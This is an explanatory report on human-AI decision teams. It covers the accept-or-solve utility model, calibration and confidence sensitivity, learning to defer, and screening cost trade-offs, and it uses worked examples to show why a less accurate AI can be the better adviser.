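# When a less accurate AI makes a better teammate: the decision theory and the evidence

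## Standalone accuracy, team utility and the choice to accept or solve

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to judge which patients are likely to return to hospital, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Developers mostly compare these systems by standalone accuracy, the share of cases an AI gets right when nobody checks or overrides it. This measure suits a system that works alone, but it can give the wrong ranking for systems that advise people, because a less accurate AI sometimes leaves the person who uses it better off.

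Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that people could do better with a less accurate assistant. In their experiment, 110 online participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots, named the most common of four colours, and rated how sure they were. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, from 0 to 100, and could change their own answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. The experimenters set how often each assistant was right and how well its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. One group's assistant was right 66% of the time, but its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. That group's accuracy rose from 57% alone to 67% with help. Another group's assistant was right only 55% of the time but was nearly always more confident when right than when wrong. That group's accuracy rose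 from 57% to 78%.

A person who follows the 55% assistant whenever it is confident gets nearly all of its correct answers, and on the other 45% of trials falls back on a first guess that is right 57% of the time. If the AI's errors fall on trials of ordinary difficulty for people, this gives an accuracy of about 81% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57), and the participants came close to it. With the 66% assistant, nothing shows which answers to distrust, so a person has to rely mostly on their own certainty. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, and the near-perfect confidence was set by the experiment rather than taken from a real model, but the gap in final accuracy between these two groups is large. A further group used an assistant with 66% accuracy and equally sharp confidence. They also finished at 78%, from a slightly lower start, so the extra eleven points of AI accuracy helped them little.

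### Accepting or solving

People in the dots experiment worked out every answer before they saw the AI's, so the AI saved them no effort. At work, people often use AI to save effort. *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models such work as a choice between two actions. The AI gives an answer and a confidence, and the person either accepts the answer as it stands or ignores it and solves the case alone. The payoff depends on whether the final decision is right and how much effort it took. Bansal and colleagues chose this as a simple first case, and they expected real users to combine the AI's view with their own.

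Suppose a clerk files supplier invoices under budget categories, and a program suggests a category for each invoice along with a confidence. If the program would file 90 out of 100 invoices correctly on its own, its standalone accuracy is 90%. Human accuracy, written a, is the probability that the user is right on a case they solve themselves. In this example it is 95%.

The checking cost, λ, is the value of the time spent solving, measured in correct decisions. If the firm values twenty minutes of the clerk's time as much as one correctly filed invoice, an invoice that takes five minutes to work out has λ = 0.25. The mistake penalty, β, is the loss from a wrong final decision when a correct one is worth 1. Correcting a stationery bill entered in the wrong column might cost about as much as a correct entry is worth (β = 1), while a payment to the wrong supplier might cost ten times as much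 (β = 10).

The acceptance policy is the rule by which the user decides which AI answers to accept. The clerk might accept everything above 80% confidence, everything except handwritten invoices, or everything when busy. The rule determines two quantities. The accepted share, κ, is the fraction of cases on which the user accepts the AI's answer, and the accepted accuracy, r, is the AI's accuracy on those cases. Suppose the clerk accepts 70 of the hundred suggestions and 68 of these are right. Then κ is 0.7 and r is about 0.97. The program was also right on another 22 invoices, but the clerk worked those out by hand, so the firm gained nothing from those correct answers.

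Team utility is the average value of the team's final decisions minus the cost of the human effort spent on them. With β = 1, the 70 accepted invoices contribute 68 − 2 = 66 units. The clerk solves the other 30 and on average gets 28.5 right and 1.5 wrong, which contributes 27 units, minus 7.5 for the clerk's time. The total is 85.5 units over 100 invoices, a team utility of 0.855. Accepting every suggestion would have given 0.80, and solving every invoice by hand would have given 0.65.

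### Calibration and expected utility

How well a rule such as "accept above 80%" serves the clerk depends on what the program's percentages mean. The program's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. For example, a calibrated program is right about 80% of the invoices it marks at 80%. Similarly, a weather forecaster's predictions are calibrated if rain falls on seven of the ten days given a 70% chance of rain.

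Calibration alone is not enough for a user to know which answers to check. A program that is right on 66% of cases and attaches "66%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers call the ability to make this distinction metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving metacognitive sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

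An AI can also sort fairly well while its calibration is very poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. On the 87 problems left after an audit, the average stated probability was 62%, but the model resolved only nine, or about 10%. Yet the sensitivity measure was 0.71. The model resolved four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician who took the probabilities literally would have greatly overestimated the model's chances, but would have saved time by using them to choose where to start. The ranking result is tentative because there were only nine successes, several of them from linked proofs.

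Expected utility is the average payoff of an action, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For the clerk with β = 1, working out an invoice by hand has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.65. Accepting a suggestion with a calibrated confidence of 80% gives 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the clerk should solve that invoice by hand. At 90%, accepting gives 0.80, so the clerk should accept. The break-even confidence is 82.5%. With β = 10, the clerk should solve the invoice by hand even at 90%, because accepting gives 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and solving gives 0.95 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2.

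All of this assumes that the program's 90% figure is accurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attached about 98% confidence to its answers and was right about 82% of the time. A clerk who trusted the 98% would expect 0.96 per invoice and get 0.64, slightly less than from doing the work by hand. The same model was far better calibrated on another task, so a user cannot assume that calibration on one task will hold on the next. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, one by 29 points.

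Users also can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Five models scored worse than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and reports 25% confidence. The single human tester got 70.5% of the questions right and scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% right and scored 0.103. The paper's headline finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated has weaker support, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score to three decimals.

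### Origin of the question

The question grew out of research on what users believe about their AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), which shares only its main title with Li and Steyvers's paper, studied how well people learn an AI's error region. This is the set of cases on which the AI is wrong, described by features a user could recognise. A hospital classifier might fail, for example, on older patients with high blood pressure. The user's mental model is their set of beliefs about when the AI is right or wrong. Where those beliefs do not match the error region, the user either trusts a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one. In an assembly-line game where the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation was four times the reward for accepting a right one (β = 4), players did better when the error region was simple to describe. A companion paper, *A Case for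 Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), addressed how to update an AI without upsetting the expectations its users have built up over many interactions.

In 2020 Bansal and colleagues answered "No" to the question of whether the most accurate AI is the best possible teammate for a human. They compared it to tennis, where the best-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) softened the answer to "not necessarily" in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, the version published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The weaker wording fits their data, in which the gains from training a model for the team were often small and in some settings nil. They also warned that the acceptance policy they had studied can be dangerous in practice, because a user who accepts every confident answer stops deliberating about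 it.

Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a system that switches between two specialised models. Each is less accurate alone than a standard model, but the paper reports team accuracy up to 9% higher with the system than with the standard model.

### Comparing two AIs and beating both team members

The claim that a less accurate AI can be the better adviser compares two AIs used by the same person. It is easy to confuse with the claim that a person and an AI together outperform either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, uses "human augmentation" for a team that does better than the person alone and "human-AI synergy" for a team that does better than either the person or the AI alone. On average, the studies showed augmentation but no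 synergy.

In an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis* and found the same pattern. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The second estimate is less certain because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits.

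Standalone accuracy doesn't settle which of two AIs a given person should use. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they reach 70%, because they keep overriding it on instinct. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they reach 85%, because they have learned to recognise its mistakes. The less accurate AI is the better adviser, but with either one the team does worse than the AI would alone. Letting the 95% system run unattended would therefore be more accurate than either team, though Bansal and colleagues gave one reason it may not be possible: the law may prohibit complete automation. Where the law allows it, choosing between the two advisers matters less than deciding whether to automate.

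Li and Steyvers tested the two claims separately. Among the four assistants with 66% accuracy, sharper confidence made participants more likely to outperform both their own first answers and the AI. They also compared the 55% assistant with the 66% assistants that had less sharp confidence. Participants did significantly worse with those more accurate assistants, including one whose confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones well (0.89 on the sensitivity measure).

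*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the missing synergy. In its model, a worker who correctly weighs her own evidence and the AI's is never less accurate than the better of the two sources, so when a team does worse than that source, the cause is how the person uses the advice. In this report, the rational-user benchmark is the team utility reached by a user who knows how reliable the AI is, weighs its advice correctly and shares the team's goal. Real users can fall far short of it. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated that these people gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight a rational user would, and GPT-4o alone did better than the people it assisted.

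### What can outweigh accuracy

When an AI's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, the user can put effort only where it helps, as in the dots experiment. An AI that errs more often can also do less damage if its errors are minor or easy to catch. Predictable errors help even without a confidence score, and *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a paper on a research programme in explainable AI, suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may therefore make a better partner than a complex and more capable one. As an AI improves, people may also check its work less and miss mistakes they would once have caught.

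## The accept-or-solve model: how a less accurate AI can win

Bansal and colleagues published a model in 2021 that fits a clerk who accepts some of a program's suggestions and works out the rest by hand. It uses only basic algebra and separates the part of an AI's accuracy that helps the team from the part that doesn't. An AI that is right less often overall can be the better adviser if it is both confident and right on more cases.

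### Payoffs and assumptions

The user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case, and the final decision is either right or wrong. This gives four possible payoffs:

| | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| User solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Solving reduces the payoff by λ whether or not the user gets the case right. For the clerk with λ = 0.25 and β = 1, an invoice filed by hand is worth 0.75 if filed correctly and −1.25 if filed wrongly.

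In the table, a right decision is worth 1 and accepting takes no effort, but these choices only fix the units. If accepting does take some effort, λ is the extra effort of solving. If a right decision is worth some other amount, dividing every payoff by that amount gives the same table. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward as a separate quantity and arrives at an equivalent rule.

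Bansal and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The user either accepts or solves, and never uses the AI's answer as a second opinion.
2. A wrong decision costs at least as much as a right one is worth (β ≥ 1).
3. Solving takes more effort than accepting (λ > 0).
4. The user is equally accurate on every case they solve, with probability a.
5. The user chooses the action with the higher expected utility and takes the AI's confidence at face value.

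The algebra also works for mistake penalties below 1, and Holstein and colleagues require only a positive penalty. The other assumptions matter more, and some are doubtful for real users.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose the AI gives an answer with confidence p. Accepting it pays 1 with probability p and −β with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility is (1 + β)p − β. Solving the case has the same form, with the user's accuracy in place of the AI's confidence and the effort subtracted: (1 + β)a − β − λ. The user should accept when the first expression is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

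accept if p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Getting a case wrong instead of right lowers the team's payoff by 1 + β, because the team loses the reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of β. The term λ/(1 + β) is therefore the largest drop in the chance of being right that a user should tolerate to avoid the work. For the clerk it is 0.25/2, or 12.5 percentage points, which gives the break-even confidence of 82.5% found earlier. With β = 10 it is 2.3 points, and the threshold rises to 92.7%.

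The threshold for accepting a suggestion is below the user's own accuracy whenever solving takes effort. The clerk is right 95% of the time by hand but should still accept a suggestion that is 85% likely to be right. Holstein and colleagues see this as a structural cause of overreliance, because even a perfectly informed and rational user will accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. They suggest paying a bonus for each case the user solves correctly. A bonus of λ/a raises the threshold to a, the user's own accuracy.

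Whether accepting at 85% is a mistake depends on who bears the cost of the effort. If the firm could use the clerk's five minutes for something else, λ is a cost to the team and the clerk is right to accept. If λ only reflects the clerk's dislike of tedious work, the firm would prefer the clerk to solve the invoice, and a bonus makes sense. Team utility includes λ as a cost to the team, so the threshold above maximises it.

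### The gain over working alone

Once the user follows some acceptance policy, the accepted share κ and the accepted accuracy r determine how much the AI helps. On the accepted cases, the average payoff is (1 + β)r − β. On the rest, the user works alone and gets (1 + β)a − β − λ, which is also what they would get on every case without an AI. Subtracting the utility of working alone from the team's utility leaves the gain:

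gain = κ[(1 + β)(r − a) + λ]

Accepting a suggestion changes the chance of a right decision from a to r, which is worth (1 + β)(r − a), and saves the user λ in effort. The clerk accepts 70 suggestions, 68 of them right, so the gain is 0.7 × (2 × 0.021 + 0.25), or about 0.205. Adding the 0.65 the clerk achieves alone gives the team utility of 0.855 found earlier by counting invoices.

The formula does not include the AI's accuracy on the cases the user solves, although standalone accuracy does, since it averages over all cases. Two AIs with the same κ and r give the same team utility, even if one would have been right on 90% of the remaining cases and the other on 50%. An AI can therefore be less accurate on those cases without reducing team utility, and if that allows it to be confident and right on more of the other cases, the team gains.

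If the AI's confidence is calibrated and the user follows the threshold, the gain is never negative, because the user accepts only when accepting is worth at least as much as solving. The gain is zero if the AI's confidence never reaches the threshold, no matter how often the AI is right.

### Two models compared

Suppose the user is always right when they solve a case (a = 1), solving costs half a correct decision (λ = 0.5), and β = 1. The threshold is 0.75, and the user's utility alone is 0.5. Two calibrated models are available:

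- Model A is 98% confident on half of the cases and 72% confident on the other half. Its standalone accuracy is 85%.
- Model B is 98% confident on 70% of the cases and 50% confident on the other 30%. Its standalone accuracy is 83.6%.

The user accepts the 98% answers from either model and solves everything else. Accepting one of these answers instead of solving the case adds 2 × (0.98 − 1) + 0.5 = 0.46 to utility. Model A gives 98% answers on half of the cases, so team utility is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.73. Model B gives them on 70%, so team utility is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.822.

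Model B is more accurate than model A on 20% of the cases (98% instead of 72%) and less accurate on 30% (50% instead of 72%). The improvement adds 5.2 points to standalone accuracy and the decline removes 6.6, so model B ends up 1.4 points behind. But the improvement lifts the first group of cases above the threshold, so the user no longer has to solve them. The user would have solved the second group with either model.

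Over 1,000 cases, the user of model B solves 300 instead of 500, which saves 100 units of effort. They also accept 14 wrong answers instead of 10, a loss of 8 units, so the net benefit is 92 units, or 0.092 per case. The final decisions are slightly worse with model B, at 98.6% right against 99.0%, and its advantage comes entirely from the effort it saves. A hospital that counted only diagnostic errors would choose model A.

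Both models are calibrated, but model B's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones more sharply. On Li and Steyvers's sensitivity measure, model A scores about 0.75 and model B about 0.87 (counting ties as half). A calibrated model that gave 85% confidence on every case would be as accurate as model A but would not separate the cases at all. The user would accept everything, and team utility would be 0.70.

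Better separation helps only if it puts cases above the threshold. With these numbers, a case is worth 0.5 to the team at any confidence below 75%, because the user solves it. Above 75%, its expected value rises steadily to 1 at full confidence. Raising the AI's accuracy on a case from 50% to 72% adds nothing, while raising it from 72% to 98% adds 0.46. A model whose confidence ranged from 50% to 74% could rank its answers very well and still not help this user.

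### When model B's lead grows, shrinks or disappears

The table shows team utility for the same two models under other values of human accuracy, checking cost and mistake penalty. In each row, the user applies that row's threshold.

| a | λ | β | Threshold | Team utility with A | Team utility with B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.730 | 0.822 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.700 | 0.762 | 0.062 |
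| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.700 | 0.672 | −0.028 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.672 | −0.028 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.690 | 0.766 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.056 |

**Human accuracy.** When a falls to 97%, the threshold falls to 72% and the user starts accepting all of model A's answers. Model B's lead peaks here at 0.104. As a falls further, the team with model A stays at 0.70, but the team with model B does worse because the user still solves 30% of the cases and gets more of them wrong. The two teams tie when a is about 80%. Below 75%, the user should accept every answer from both models, so the team with model A does better because model A is right more often.

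In the middle of this range, model B's advantage comes instead from its user's checking. With a = 0.9, the team using model B is right on 95.6% of cases, and the team using model A on only 85%. The user of model A never checks, because an answer with a 72% chance of being right is just good enough to accept. Model B's 50% answers are clearly too unreliable to accept unchecked, so its user checks them and the final decisions improve.

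The comparison depends on how accurate the person is on the cases where the AI is unsure. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, so assuming that a person is equally accurate on every case can make model B look better than it is. A radiologist who reads 99% of routine scans correctly but only 80% of ambiguous ones should be treated as 80% accurate here, and would do about equally well with either model.

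The pattern is specific to these two models. Bansal and colleagues found in experiments on datasets that the advantage of training a model for the team mostly grew as the human's assumed accuracy fell.

**Checking cost.** When λ is below 0.04, a perfectly accurate user does best to solve every case by hand, so the choice of model makes no difference. Model B's lead then grows with λ, because model B saves more checking, and peaks at 0.104 when λ = 0.56. Above that point, the user of model A stops checking altogether. The models tie when λ is about 0.91, and model A leads at higher values.

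The effect of the mistake penalty β depends on whether the AI's confident answers are more accurate than the user. A perfectly accurate user introduces errors by accepting answers that are 98% accurate, so a higher penalty makes accepting less attractive. Model B's lead shrinks slowly and disappears at β = 24, where the user should solve everything. If the user is right only 95% of the time, accepting those answers prevents errors as well as saving effort, so model B's lead grows with the penalty, from 0.092 at β = 1 to 0.166 at β = 10.

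**Calibration.** The results above depend on accurate confidence scores. Model B's user accepts more answers, so overconfident scores would reduce that team's utility more. In the original example, if model B's 98% answers were right only 82% of the time, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in the question-answering audit described earlier, team utility would fall to 0.598, below the 0.73 with a calibrated model A. Model B needs to be right on at least 91.4% of those answers to stay ahead of a calibrated model A. If both models were overconfident to the same degree, model B would still lead, but only by 0.028.

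The accept-or-solve model assumes that the AI's errors on cases the user solves don't affect how the user treats its other answers. This is questionable if the user sees those errors. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* drops the assumption. In its model, people decide alone when they feel confident. When they don't, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the rate at which it agreed with them on the cases where they were confident. The paper adopts this rule because earlier studies found that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure.

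A similar rule removes model B's lead. Suppose the user compares the AI's answers with their own on the cases they solve, and accepts each 98% answer with a probability equal to the rate of agreement. Model A agrees with the perfectly accurate user on 72% of the solved cases and model B on 50%. The accepted share falls to 36% with model A and 35% with model B, and team utility is 0.666 with A and 0.661 with B. This is an illustration, not a prediction, because nobody has measured how quickly users of such models lose trust. In this example, errors on solved cases do no harm only if the user doesn't see them or doesn't hold them against the AI.

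### Why a model has to give something up

Models A and B are made-up examples, and they don't explain why a developer couldn't build one model with the strengths of both. Bansal and colleagues explain this geometrically. They draw several equal-sized clusters of points in two colours, and a linear classifier has to separate the colours with one straight line. The classifier's confidence rises with distance from the line. A grey band on both sides of the line marks the region where confidence is below the threshold, and the user solves any case inside it.

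Ordinary training produces a line that puts one of the clusters on the correct side but inside the grey band, so the user has to solve those points even though the classifier is right about them. With a different line, this cluster falls outside the band and the user can accept those answers, but another cluster ends up on the wrong side. The team does better with the second line, although the classifier is less accurate.

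With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a perfectly accurate user, a cluster is worth 1 per case if the user accepts right answers, 0.5 if the user solves it, and −1 if the user accepts wrong answers. Moving a cluster out of the band therefore gains 0.5 per case if the user then accepts right answers. If no other clusters are affected, this exchange helps the team only when the sacrificed cluster starts in the band and stays there. If the classifier had been confidently right about the sacrificed cluster, moving that cluster into the band would cancel the gain. If the classifier became confidently wrong about it, the team would lose far more than it gained.

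Bansal and colleagues say that training for accuracy may hurt the team when the model has a "fixed inductive bias". Inductive bias means the built-in assumptions that limit which patterns a model can learn. A linear classifier can only draw a straight boundary, so improving the boundary in one place can make it worse in another. A more flexible model could avoid this tradeoff by bending the boundary around both clusters. When Bansal and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a similar arrangement, the most accurate linear classifier got about 86% of them right, and a small neural network got them all right.

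Standard training does not maximise accuracy directly. It usually minimises log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Log-loss penalises confident errors heavily, and it already rewards some of the separation that helps a team. Model A's log-loss is 0.35 and model B's is 0.28 (lower is better), so a developer comparing them on log-loss would choose model B. But log-loss also rewards improvements below the threshold, which the team can't use. A calibrated model that was 98% confident on 55% of the cases and 50% confident on the rest would have a log-loss of 0.37, worse than model A's, and be right only 76.4% of the time, but its team utility would be higher, at 0.753.

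### Systems that choose which cases to hand over

In the accept-or-solve model, the user sees every answer and decides which ones to check. A separate line of research, called learning to defer, lets the system make that choice. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that either makes a prediction, which becomes the final decision, or outputs "PASS" and leaves the decision to a person. Some online platforms moderate content in a similar way. An algorithm filters the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*).

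*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that an already trained model should defer to a human when its expected loss exceeds the human's by more than the cost of calling on the human. If the loss is the chance of a wrong answer and the cost is c, the model should defer when its confidence is below a − c. Setting c = λ/(1 + β) gives the same acceptance threshold as before.

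Madras and colleagues also proved that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to an older method called rejection learning, in which the system receives a fixed penalty for each case it passes on. So under the assumptions of the accept-or-solve model, a system with calibrated confidence would hand over exactly the cases that a rational user would choose to solve.

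Who makes the decision starts to matter when human accuracy varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a rare form without pigment. Based on the model's confidence alone, these cases should go to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. A system can learn this from records of the doctor's past decisions, whereas in the accept-or-solve model the doctor would have to know their own weakness and therefore accept a low-confidence answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites research from 2022 which found that how well people perform with AI depends on who delegates to whom and on how well people assess their own abilities.

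Users have an advantage when they know something the system doesn't. A clerk who has heard that a supplier changed its name can distrust a suggestion made with 95% confidence for that supplier's invoice, whereas a system that decides when to defer would file the invoice without showing it to anyone. Learning to defer also requires letting the AI make final decisions, which the law may prohibit.

The trade-off between standalone accuracy and team performance appears in both settings, and for the same reason. Mozannar and Sontag showed that if a model can learn any pattern, the best classifier for a deferring system is the one that is most accurate on its own, and only the rule for handing over cases needs to change. In their example of a limited model, the classifier is again a straight line, and the data contain two groups, with the human expert perfect on the larger one. A line fitted to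 all the data is likely to classify neither group well. It is better to fit the line to the smaller group only and send the larger group to the expert, although that classifier would do badly alone. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, found support for this on images of galaxies and lymph-node tissue, where training a model together with its rule for consulting people helped most when the model was small.

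The cost of deferring a case can also rise when the experts are busy, whereas the accept-or-solve model keeps λ constant. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model backed by a limited number of human experts, where the cost of deferring depends on the current state of the system. In the earlier example, a limit on human time favours model B. If the user has time to solve only 30% of the cases, they can still solve every case on which model B is unsure. With model A, they have to accept the AI's answer on 20% of the cases at 72% confidence, and team utility drops from 0.73 to 0.718. Model B's lead grows from 0.092 to 0.104.

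*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a third arrangement, in which the user decides whether to hand over a case before seeing any answer and does not review the result. This fits AI agents that book travel or buy goods on someone's behalf. The user can't consult the AI's confidence on the particular case, so they judge by the kind of task. In the paper's example, users of a flight-booking agent never let it book business trips, because these depend on company rules and a schedule that the agent doesn't know. Its developer should then drop business travel from the training data and improve the agent on personal trips, even if this makes it worse at business trips.

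Greenwood and colleagues proved that the best agent for such a team can outperform the most accurate standalone agent by an arbitrarily large margin. The proof concerns the most extreme cases, so it doesn't indicate how large the difference is in practice. Finding the best agent is computationally hard in general, because users change what they delegate whenever the agent changes. A developer can repeatedly retrain the agent on the tasks that people currently give it, but this process can settle on a design that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In their simulations, the resulting agents often still performed quite well.

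The arrangements can be combined. Bansal and colleagues point out that a system that defers on some cases still answers the others, and anyone overseeing those answers will form their own view of which to trust. A developer would then have to account for both the system's rule for deferring and the user's rule for accepting.

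## When some mistakes cost more or are harder to catch

The accept-or-solve model applies the same penalty, β, to every wrong decision, and standalone accuracy also counts all errors equally. This is a poor fit for finding rare problems, such as fraud, tumours or faulty parts. A miss is a problem the AI fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a case with nothing wrong. A false alarm on an honest payment takes up a few minutes of a bank employee's time, while a missed fraudulent payment can cost the bank the whole amount.

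Misses are often harder to catch as well, because many teams have a person check only the cases that an AI flags. An employee who opens a flagged payment can see that it is legitimate and release it, but nobody opens the unflagged payments, so any fraud among them goes through. Radiologists who use computer-aided mammography, by contrast, are supposed to read the whole image, so they can still find a tumour that the software didn't mark.

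### A screening example

When people check only what the AI flags, the team's cost is:

team cost = (cases flagged × checking cost) + (misses × cost of a miss)

A lower cost means a higher team utility. Counting in checks is easier here than counting in correct decisions, so one check has a cost of 1.

The formula describes an ideal human checker, who checks every flagged case and no others, with the same effort for each check however many there are. The checker always reaches the right answer, so a false alarm only adds one check to the team's work.

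Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. AI X finds 60 of the 100 and raises 19 false alarms. It makes 59 errors, so its standalone accuracy is 97.05%. AI Y finds 95 and raises 190 false alarms. It makes 195 errors, so its accuracy is 90.25%. An AI that never flagged anyone would be more accurate than Y, at 95%.

If one miss is as bad as 50 checks, the team using X does 79 checks and misses 40 people, which is equivalent to 2,079 checks. The team using Y does 285 checks and misses five people, which is equivalent to 535. Y finds 35 more patients with 206 more checks, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is worse than about 5.9 checks (206/35).

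The table adds two policies that need no AI, checking nobody and checking everybody. In the accuracy column, they count as AIs that flag nobody or everybody.

| Whom the clinic checks | Accuracy of the flags | Cost if a miss costs 1 | 5 | 50 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95% | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| People flagged by X | 97.05% | 119 | 279 | 2,079 | 16,079 |
| People flagged by Y | 90.25% | 290 | 310 | 535 | 2,285 |
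| Everybody | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

X has the highest accuracy but is the best option only when a miss is between about 1.3 and 5.9 times as bad as a check. If a check is almost as bad as a miss, perhaps because it is a painful biopsy for a mild disease, the clinic should check nobody. Y is best when a miss is between 5.9 and 343 times as bad as a check, and above that the clinic should check everybody. When a miss is 50 times as bad, checking all 2,000 people would be slightly better than using X.

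The break-even point also depends on how rare the disease is. If only 20 of the 2,000 people had it and each AI kept its detection and false-alarm rates, Y would find seven more patients than X and need about 185 more checks. Y would then be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 26 times as bad as a check. If one person in 1,000 had the disease, a miss would have to be more than about 258 times as bad.

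This matters when developers test an AI on data with more problems than real work contains. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents at finding defects in financial memos. With most of the models, the team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. On the test memos, the extra catches were worth it if a miss was worse than 0.4 to 1.3 false alarms, depending on the model. If only 1% to 5% of the items had defects, that threshold would be roughly 10 to 60 times higher. At a defect rate of 2%, the team was never the best of the setups compared, even when a miss was as bad as 200 false alarms. Taking the majority answer of three attempts was best until a miss was as bad as about 15 to 55 false alarms.

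### Checkers who make mistakes or get tired

Real checkers overlook some of the problems an AI flags. If the clinic's doctor recognises 80% of the sick people the AI flags, the cost rises to 2,679 with X and 1,485 with Y. The increase is larger with Y because more of its patients depend on the doctor, and the break-even price rises from 5.9 to 7.4 checks. In general, the break-even price is 5.9 divided by the share of flagged sick people the doctor recognises.

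That share can be low. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. At 30%, the break-even point in the screening example would be about 20 checks, and Y would still be better at 50. That 30% may be too low for screening, because a flag that points to a specific problem probably helps a checker more than a draft with an unmarked error. The physicians also caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people can notice what an AI left out if their job is to read the whole output.

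*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both kinds of failure for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. An AI flagged suspected payment errors, reviewers tried to correct them, and the simulation counted how many jurisdictions would reach an error-reduction target. In the main setting, the AI flagged 80% of the detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target whichever rate was lowered to 60%, because the team corrected 48% of the detectable errors either way. When reviewers also did ordinary checks on the unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached the target with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers. The results differed because ordinary checks could catch errors that the AI missed, but nobody rechecked flagged cases that a reviewer got wrong.

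A checker can also wrongly confirm a false alarm. Suppose that treating a healthy person costs as much as missing a sick one, 50 checks. If the doctor confirms 10% of the false alarms, this adds 95 to the cost with X and 950 with Y, and Y still has the lower total cost. If the doctor confirms more than about 18%, X has the lower total cost. So if unnecessary treatment is very harmful, the case for Y depends on the checker being good at rejecting false alarms.

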